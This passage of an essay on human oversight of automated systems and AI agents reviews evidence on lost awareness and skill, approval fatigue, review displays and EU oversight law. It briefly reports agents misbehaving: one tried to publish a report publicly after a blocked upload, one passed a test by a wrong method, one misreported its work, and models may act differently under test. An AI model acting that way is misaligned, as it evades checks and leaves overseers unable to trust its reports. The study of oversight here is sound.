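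Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that recommends a treatment, for example, has a higher degree than one that only summarises a patient's symptoms. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by their results on each measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is positive if the measure tended to rise with more automation and negative if it tended to fall, so a negative value is bad for performance and SA but good for workload.

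| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit is better established than the harm. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the p-values for performance after a breakdown and for SA would be about 0.06 and 0.10, so neither result would be statistically significant. SA fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Some SA measures counted errors such as following wrong advice, so part of the SA result reflects performance rather than awareness.

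The researchers also looked at six experiments in which automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them. The correlation between this shift and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and they concluded that people should keep some part in choosing what to do. But only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The advice fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but it needs more evidence.

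Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect on experts by reanalysing a study of licensed crews in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and then a valve failed to close. More automation did not make them worse at handling the fault, and it improved their scores on a measure of SA.

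Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The fault was in the plant, while the automation kept working. The SA questions were about which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The study had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. Finally, it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

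The first objection is the most serious, because a working aid could well help people deal with a broken valve. But operators face faults in the plant as well as in their computers, so the result still matters to anyone designing such an aid. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion. They also suspect, more broadly, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, nobody could use laboratory averages to predict how people in a control room would perform. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open, which seems right, since a study of eight crews can't refute the effect and the experiments on students don't show whether it holds for experts.

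### The automation conundrum

Endsley describes a related problem in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), which she calls the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it have lower SA and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. The conundrum adds reliability to the lumberjack effect, which concerns how much of the task the machine does. Engineers can therefore make supervision harder by removing faults.

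Reports that car companies filed in California show how much a supervising driver's experience can vary. Endsley lists how far each company's test cars drove between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving and a person took over. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz cars drove 4.5 miles between disengagements and Waymo cars drove 5,596. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the Mercedes driver would take over every nine minutes, which is a constant reminder to pay attention. The Waymo driver would take over about every 187 hours, and so could get used to doing nothing over more than a month of full-time work before having to react in time.

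Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion in 1983, when she suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She argues that artificially adding failures to keep people alert is a poor substitute, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

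The conundrum describes a tendency whose strength depends on what else the person is doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' SA deteriorated when they turned to other tasks. But when researchers had motivated or told drivers to look for objects on the road, their SA was better with automation than without it. Findings on partly automated cars, which still require the driver to watch the road, are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more, while others disagreed about whether mental workload fell.

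### Lost awareness and lost skill

A person who is out of the loop may lack current information, the skill to use it, or both. The operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to regain their awareness of the plant. Recovering lost skill takes practice, so studying the displays isn't enough. An investigator could tell the two problems apart by giving the person time to study the situation before taking over. If the person then performs normally, the problem was a lack of awareness.

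Whether lost awareness or lost skill matters more depends on how much time the operator has. If a plant can run safely for several minutes, a skilled operator can work out what is happening before acting. If it fails within seconds, even a skilled operator can't, and Bainbridge says an automatic system must respond. If no reliable system can do so and a failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

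Skills don't all fade at the same rate. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decay, but these results suggest that the mental skills are more vulnerable. The researchers did not follow the pilots over time, though, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

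The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared results at four Polish centres from the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. The table shows how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

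| Period | AI in use | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large (p = .009), and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A missed adenoma can later become cancer, so the loss would matter to patients if AI caused it.

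The comparison can't establish that it did, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The doctors performed 1,382 recorded examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they may have been more rushed. The bottom row of the table is also hard to explain by lost skill alone, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the AI only partly made up for the skill they had lost, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

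Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive on days without the AI because they had grown used to its highlighting. Such a change of habit might reverse quickly once they went back to working alone. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away for several weeks and see whether the rate recovered.

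Bainbridge worried that later generations would never acquire the skills. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the experiment covered only one session of learning and did not measure what happens to skills people already have.

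Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps and may ask a user to approve them. They argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research on declining critical thinking and on weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. But weaker connectivity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of it, and does not show that they have become less able to write. There is better evidence that people learn less when a machine does the work than that months of oversight damage an expert's judgement.

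### When automation still does more good than harm

Automation can improve SA by leaving people more time to look around, but some kinds can also leave them less ready to take over when the automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a changing control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. People had higher SA and a lower workload when the machine chose among the options, but they recovered less well from failures when it had been carrying out the actions.

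Even if supervisors get worse at catching a machine's failures, total harm may fall if the machine fails rarely enough. As an invented example, suppose that people working by hand cause five accidents in every 1,000 tasks. One machine fails ten times in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisors catch eight of those failures. A more reliable machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, but its supervisors have become so inattentive that they catch only a fifth of its failures. If every uncaught failure causes an accident, the first machine causes two accidents per 1,000 tasks and the second causes an average of 0.8.

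| Who does the work | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share that supervisors miss | Accidents per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by hand | – | – | 5 |
| Less reliable machine | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| More reliable machine | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

The supervisors of the more reliable machine are four times as likely to miss a failure, as the conundrum predicts, but they have the fewest accidents. The less reliable machine would be the safer choice if each accident with the more reliable one did more than 2.5 times as much damage.

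Lost skill leads to more accidents when the machine is unavailable. Suppose the more reliable machine is out of service for 5% of tasks, and its supervisors, out of practice, now cause 15 accidents per 1,000 tasks by hand instead of five. The overall rate rises from 0.8 to about 1.5 accidents per 1,000 tasks. That is still well below the original five, but almost half of the accidents now happen while people are doing the work themselves.

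## What must the overseer of an AI system know, and do overseers know it?

How many failures an overseer catches depends partly on what she knows when she has to approve an action or step in. The overseer of an AI agent may have to judge an action she did not plan, after an hour of work she did not watch. Endsley's theory can help list what she needs to know, and recent studies give some idea of how much of this overseers actually know.

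### Three kinds of awareness

In her 2023 paper *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, Endsley divides the SA people need when working with AI into taskwork SA (awareness of the job), agent SA (awareness of the AI system) and teamwork SA (awareness of how the person and the system are sharing the job). *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, adds that people need to know their own state, such as whether they are too tired to do their part.

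Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to make a set of software tests run faster. At three in the afternoon, the agent requests permission to delete a folder called "old_results", which holds 212 files. Before she approves, she should be able to answer these questions:

| Level | The job | The agent | The shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which folder is it, and when did its files last change? | What exactly is the command, and has the agent opened the files? | Did I ask for any deletions? |
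| 2. Comprehension | Are these copies, or the only record of something? | Does the agent have evidence that nobody needs them, or is it relying on the folder's name? | Is anyone else checking this, or only me? |
| 3. Projection | What will stop working without them, and could a backup restore them? | What will the agent do next if I approve, and what if I refuse? | Will I see its next step in time to stop it? |

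A typical permission prompt shows the command, which answers part of one question. Suppose the last backup ran at two in the morning and a colleague added 30 files at nine. If the developer approves the command, she can restore 182 files from the backup, but the other 30 are lost. The command looks ordinary. To see the problem, she has to compare when the backup ran with when the files were added, and the prompt shows neither.

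Refusing has consequences too, because an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. The AI company Anthropic gives an example in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about its coding agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website, but an automatic check stopped it.

### Transparency and explainability

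Designers can help the developer by showing her what the agent is doing or by explaining why it behaves as it does. Endsley calls the first transparency and the second explainability. According to the abstract of Endsley's talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, situation awareness depends most on transparency about the present and the near future. Explanations mostly cover past behavior, and they help people build a mental model of the system.

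In the example, a transparent display would show the developer before the deletion that 30 of the files have no backup. An explanation might be that the agent judged the folder unnecessary because none of the tests read from it. This would help her predict which other folders the agent might misjudge, but it would not save the files if it came after the deletion.

Mental models of AI systems can also go out of date. Slides from the National Academies (2019) point out that a system that learns from data has no written rules that users can be shown, and that its makers may update it monthly, weekly or even daily. Training people once is therefore not enough.

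Both kinds of information can be hard to use. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that an AI model's account of its own reasoning may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also describe a system of five agents that had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

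### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

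The developers rarely watched the agent run. Most had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. When they did notice trouble, it was often from an indirect cue, such as an agent taking unusually long. The captain in the basement fire noticed trouble in a similar way, when an expectation failed before anyone could explain why. Fixing the problem was difficult. One developer found that an agent would not get back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

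Reviewing the result was also hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. After each correction they felt they had to read everything again, in case the agent had changed something else. They coped by using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
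- They glanced over the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

The last shortcut means that people check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," they said. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Kahneman and Klein warn about a similar problem, in which several reports come from one unreliable source.

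Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code in important projects, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing how it worked. Others let agents work freely only on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. They may be right, but they did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers.

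### Right answers by the wrong method

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how the second shortcut can fail. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a light was on or off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average those results across the group. Its answer fell within the range the test accepted, so it passed.

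The scientists reviewed the agent's method and found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed. Suppose three flies average 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second. The middle fly's speed matches the group average of 10. If the speeds were 4, 5 and 16, the middle fly's speed would be 5, but the group average would be 8.3. Checking only the first answer would not have shown that the method could fail in this way.

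The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to check another task, in which the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. Because he knew that a walking fly moves these legs alternately, he could tell that something had already gone wrong if the two lines didn't rise and fall in opposite directions.

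But he could miss one kind of error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The plot still looks right, because the lines still alternate and the labels are off by only a fraction of a second. An expert who relies on a cue can therefore catch only the errors that disturb it.

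These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not say how common such errors were. The scientists also had an advantage over most overseers, because their job was to find the agents' mistakes.

### Longer tasks

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study could manage without watching their agents because the tasks were short. Agents can now do much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

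The exact figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. The tasks AI can complete in real work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, when the model has to succeed 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

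Even on the lower figures, an overseer may return to several hours' worth of work that she did not watch. A model's horizon is, by definition, the length of task at which it fails half the time. If she can't tell which tasks it failed, a longer horizon gives her more work to review but no more reason to trust that work.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they change files or run commands. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber discusses an earlier figure of 93%.

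A high approval rate alone does not show that people are inattentive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a careful user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to insert a dangerous one and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

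In Endsley's terms, this looks mostly like a failure to observe available data. The danger was written in the prompt, and people are unlikely to have forgotten within an hour or two what a dangerous command looks like. However, those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

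Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the agent's command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A person who writes such a rule needs Level 3 SA, because she is approving commands that the agent has not yet proposed.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight wears down the overseer. They point to approval fatigue and to the two jobs of an agent's user, who wants to finish her own work but is also supposed to question each step toward finishing it. The overseer of a power plant does not usually have to choose between watching the plant and getting something else done.

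Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on her approvals could teach a model to write confident, simple summaries, which would make the next overseer less careful. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened with agents.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions, whereas search engines return pages for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another is that better displays and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that using an explanation takes the same abilities that have been worn down, and that no display can remove the fatigue of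 a long session.

According to the third view, oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. One objection is that nobody has shown this will happen, and safety rules require oversight now. Another is that training on people's preferences probably won't achieve it, because people often prefer agreeable and confident answers to ones that make them think.

The evidence on approvals supports only part of their case. A fall from 17% to 5% during a session suggests that overseers' attention declines, and a break might restore it, but the fall does not show that they lose ability over months. If fatigue is the main problem, shorter sessions could solve much of it, but restoring lost skill would require practice without the agent. The agreement among these sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Samir Passi is an author of the developer interviews,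 *The Oversight Fallacy* and Mitchell and colleagues' paper.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, raise a different worry, that with agents "shared awareness may coexist with substantive loss of oversight". Theories of team SA assume that team members who see a situation the same way can coordinate, and that they will correct their differences as they go. Lou and colleagues give three reasons for their worry: an agent can revise its plan while carrying it out, it can produce fluent explanations with little evidence behind them, and its behaviour can change between sessions, for example when its maker updates the model.

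In the deletion example, the developer might agree with the agent that the folder is unnecessary because she got that idea from the agent's summary. Her agreement would then be no check on the agent. One could object that a shared picture that is wrong is not SA, since Endsley's definition requires the person to understand the situation correctly. The argument is stronger when the shared picture is right at first. If the developer approves an accurate plan and the agent changes it ten minutes later, she has lost oversight without making a mistake. Lou and colleagues' paper is a commentary and does not test how often this happens.

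### Summaries and displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether a better display helps. It reports three small studies using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could watch it, read its record of actions and take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the user read and believed the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping basket, but there were only two.

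The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text citing the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people's comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because they often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's steps seemed reasonable, even though an agent can look in the right place and still misread the price.

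For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links to the agent's record and highlighted screenshots. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with a standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
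| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People recognised no more errors with the new display. When they did recognise one, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271, but with so few people this could be chance. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people were less sure of the answers they wrongly accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt helped indicate errors. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. This comparison rests on only 11 mistaken answers for each display, and the true effect could be close to zero.

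The checklist may have caused the false confidence, because it put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might be worse. Some participants still found the amount of text overwhelming. However, participants could use a web browser freely in both conditions, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit for people in more of a hurry.

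### Checkpoints and deliberate friction

A checkpoint stops the agent until a person approves. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents, compared with 3% of single actions, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Some of these rejections may only reflect preferences, since a person can dislike a safe plan. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent departs from it, so the agent would still need to ask the developer before deleting the folder if the plan did not include that step.

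Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction, meaning steps that make people think before they approve. For example, an overseer might record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer "what evidence would change your mind?" Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such steps can reduce over-reliance on an AI system's advice. But an agent's user has many more decisions to make, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no test of whether friction helps people catch an agent's errors over a long session. They also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

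Friction also takes time. Fifty questions that take 30 seconds each add 25 minutes to a session, and people may begin to answer them as automatically as they approve requests. It makes more sense to use friction only for actions that are hard to reverse. For the folder, a prompt such as "30 of these files have no backup" might help more than a general question about evidence, because it gives the developer the missing fact.

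Another remedy is to have a machine check the commands. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). On these figures, a typical person adds almost nothing to the automatic check when commands are obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. They might do that better with fewer requests to read, but they would also see even fewer dangerous ones, which could make them less watchful.

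Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. If she misses several, she can take a break or hand over to someone else. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal a lapse that approval rates would not. Bainbridge objected to artificial faults because operators would stop trusting the system. That objection may matter less here, since the overseers in these studies trusted their agents too much. But after responding, overseers would need to learn which errors were planted, or they might waste time trying to repair them.

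### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor a system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and intervene or override the system. The table compares these demands with the evidence.

| What Article 14 asks | What the studies found |
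|---|---|
| Monitor for anomalies | Developers rarely watched agents at work, and testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Stay alert to automation bias | Some developers knew they were trusting an agent because they could not judge its work, and did so anyway |
| Interpret the output | People recognised about half of the wrong answers with either display |
| Intervene or override | Developers could stop an agent, but some found that correcting it partway through did not work |

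These people were mostly using coding and web-browsing tools, which are not generally high-risk systems under the Act. Someone who checks an AI system's decisions on job applicants may have more time, better training and a narrower task, so the comparison does not show that Article 14 is impossible to satisfy. It suggests that giving people the power to intervene is easier than getting them to use it, since all of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command and most did not.

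Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They think companies concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. When a system works too fast for people to follow, the National Academies committee expects the overseer to notice afterwards that it is performing badly and to switch it off or change how it works. The committee does not expect anyone to catch an error in such a system before it happens.

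The requirements of Article 14 do not apply yet because an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For high-risk AI systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The delay gives a European committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply. If those standards require only a stop button, a company could meet them even if its overseer would not know when to press it.

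## Can people become skilled at overseeing and evaluating AI?

People who oversee AI might learn when to press a stop button the way fire captains learned to sense danger, through years of experience. Whether they can depends on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, which are valid cues and practice with prompt, clear feedback. Some oversight tasks come much closer to meeting these conditions than others.

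### Four tasks compared

The ratings in this table are inferences from the two conditions. They do not come from measurements of people doing these tasks.

| Task | Valid cues | Prompt, clear feedback | Prospects for skilled intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking code that has tests | Many | Within minutes for faults the tests cover, often months for others | Good for faults that tests reveal |
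| Judging a long research report | Some, such as a source that does not support a claim | Only if someone checks the claims | Fair for a reader who knows the subject |
| Judging whether a model is honest | Unknown | Rare, because few people ever learn the truth | Poor |
| Forecasting harm from deployment | Weak beyond the short term | Late and ambiguous | Very poor for long-term forecasts |

A developer who reviews code and then runs the tests soon learns whether she missed a fault that the tests cover. Other faults take longer to appear. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which the most common concern, raised by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. Reviewers learn least about these bugs because they approve the code, hear nothing more and assume the review succeeded.

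The reader of a research report can check whether a source supports a claim. But a long report may contain hundreds of claims, and a reader who accepts a false one may never find out.

Honesty is harder to judge, because an evaluator who knows that an answer is wrong still doesn't know whether it was a mistake or a deception. A team could give evaluators feedback by instructing a model to conceal something in half of a set of conversations, asking the evaluators to pick out that half, and then telling them which conversations they got right. They might become good at recognising instructed concealment. But if a model that deceives without instructions gives different signs, the practice would make them more confident in the wrong cues.

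Long-term forecasts of harm resemble the political forecasts on which Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers. The feedback can also mislead, because if a company adds safeguards in response to a forecast, the harm may never happen and nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

One person may do several of these jobs, so fractionated expertise is likely. An evaluator with an excellent record of judging code may feel just as sure when she judges honesty.

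### Code review as recognition

There is some evidence that people who review code already work by recognition. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, studied ten developers at a multinational software company as they reviewed 34 of their colleagues' code changes. The reviews were real and lasted 1 to 75 minutes. A researcher sat beside each developer, who thought aloud as if explaining the job to a new colleague. The researchers divided the recordings into 1,159 segments and labelled each with the question the developer seemed to be asking.

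They found that developers reviewed code in two phases. In the first, the developer chose a change to review, worked out who had written it and where it belonged, and asked what it was for. Developers rarely returned to these questions later. In the second phase, they repeatedly worked to understand the code, judged it, judged the change as a whole and decided what to do next.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues match these phases to the RPD model. The developer forms expectations about the code in the first phase and looks more closely in the second when something doesn't match them. One developer, for example, saw code that seemed to register the same activity twice, expected this to crash the program, and wondered why it didn't. Developers may also mentally simulate what would happen if the change went live.

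The match is the researchers' interpretation, made after they analysed their recordings. They did not test it against a rival account, count how often developers compared options, or check whether the reviews caught the faults. The study therefore describes how developers review code but can't show how good they are at it.

It does show how much the developers relied on knowing the author. One developer noticed that the author had run a testing framework for years, so he or she expected the change to include tests. Others approved changes that still needed small fixes because they trusted the author to make them. A reviewer checking code from a newly released agent can't draw on years of working with it, as they could with a colleague.

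Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced programmers took up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. In their view, newcomers can already understand code but have not yet learned the patterns of the organisation and its software.

### Why cues about models are hard to learn

A reviewer could spend a year learning a model's habits, but its maker may replace it within months. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 code changes proposed by five commercial agents with 4,027 proposed by people in the same projects. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A reviewer's knowledge of one agent's typical faults may therefore not apply to the next. The researchers followed each accepted change for 90 days, and a reviewer who waited that long for feedback might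 receive it after a new version had come out.

Cues that depend on the subject should last longer than cues that depend on the model. Ryo, the biologist who checked an agent's work by plotting the positions of a fly's front legs, knew that a walking fly moves them alternately. That is true whichever model does the analysis. Overseers probably gain more from knowing the subject well than from studying how a particular model tends to behave.

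Fluent writing is another obstacle. A person who doesn't understand a subject often hesitates or misuses its terms, while a model may write just as confidently when it is wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which draws on three rounds of evaluating several models, argues that people overlook or tolerate errors because the wording is plausible and checking takes effort. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed models' answers to questions about research papers. Some wrong answers included background or speculation that hid the main error and made it harder to check. Someone who didn't know the field could easily have accepted another answer, which compared older and newer studies only in generic terms and missed the main advance in method.

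*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, eight of whom thought many faults in AI-generated code resemble the faults people make. Almost all said some bugs are specific to AI. Three compared the faults to those of junior developers, not senior ones. Reviewers should be able to use their existing skill on the familiar faults and may need new cues only for the rest.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so cues that evaluators learn during tests may not carry over to real use.

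### Are experts better at finding AI errors?

The evidence on whether people can become skilled at overseeing AI is mostly indirect. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts agreed less with the errors than with the correct ratings. In a random pair of one error and one correct rating, the error had the lower agreement score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts detected 29% of errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Even so, they rarely changed their own ratings. The experts had some ability to spot the errors, but these figures don't show how much of it came from experience.

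A related task is telling AI-written text from a student's work. According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), practising teachers were somewhat better with high-quality texts but often took low-quality AI texts for students' writing. They seem not to have realised that AI can imitate a weak student. Their experience with students' mistakes did not help when the AI made the same ones.

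Briefly training people to look for cues has also had disappointing results. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites an older experiment in which untrained people identified text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, no better than chance. Guidelines and examples raised accuracy to only 55%. However, recognising AI-written text is a different skill from finding errors in it.

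Experience seems to change how people work with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research suggesting that experienced developers steer an agent step by step and edit its output, because they consider code from a single request unreliable. This may prevent errors even if experience doesn't make errors easier to see.

### The critical decision method

If some evaluators find more errors, others could learn from them. But skilled people often can't say what they notice. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how.

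The researchers questioned them about specific incidents using the critical decision method, which grew out of the fireground interviews. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, set out its stages. With a nurse, an interview would go roughly like this:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a recent case in which experience mattered, such as a baby the nurse believed was infected while the tests were still negative.
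2. **Hear the story.** The nurse tells it briefly, with as few interruptions as possible.
3. **Build a timeline.** Together they work out what happened when, and clear up any inconsistencies.
4. **Ask about changes in understanding.** When did she start to worry? What had she just seen, heard or felt? What did she expect to happen next?
5. **Ask about decisions.** What else could she have done? What information did she want but not have? What might a less experienced nurse have missed?
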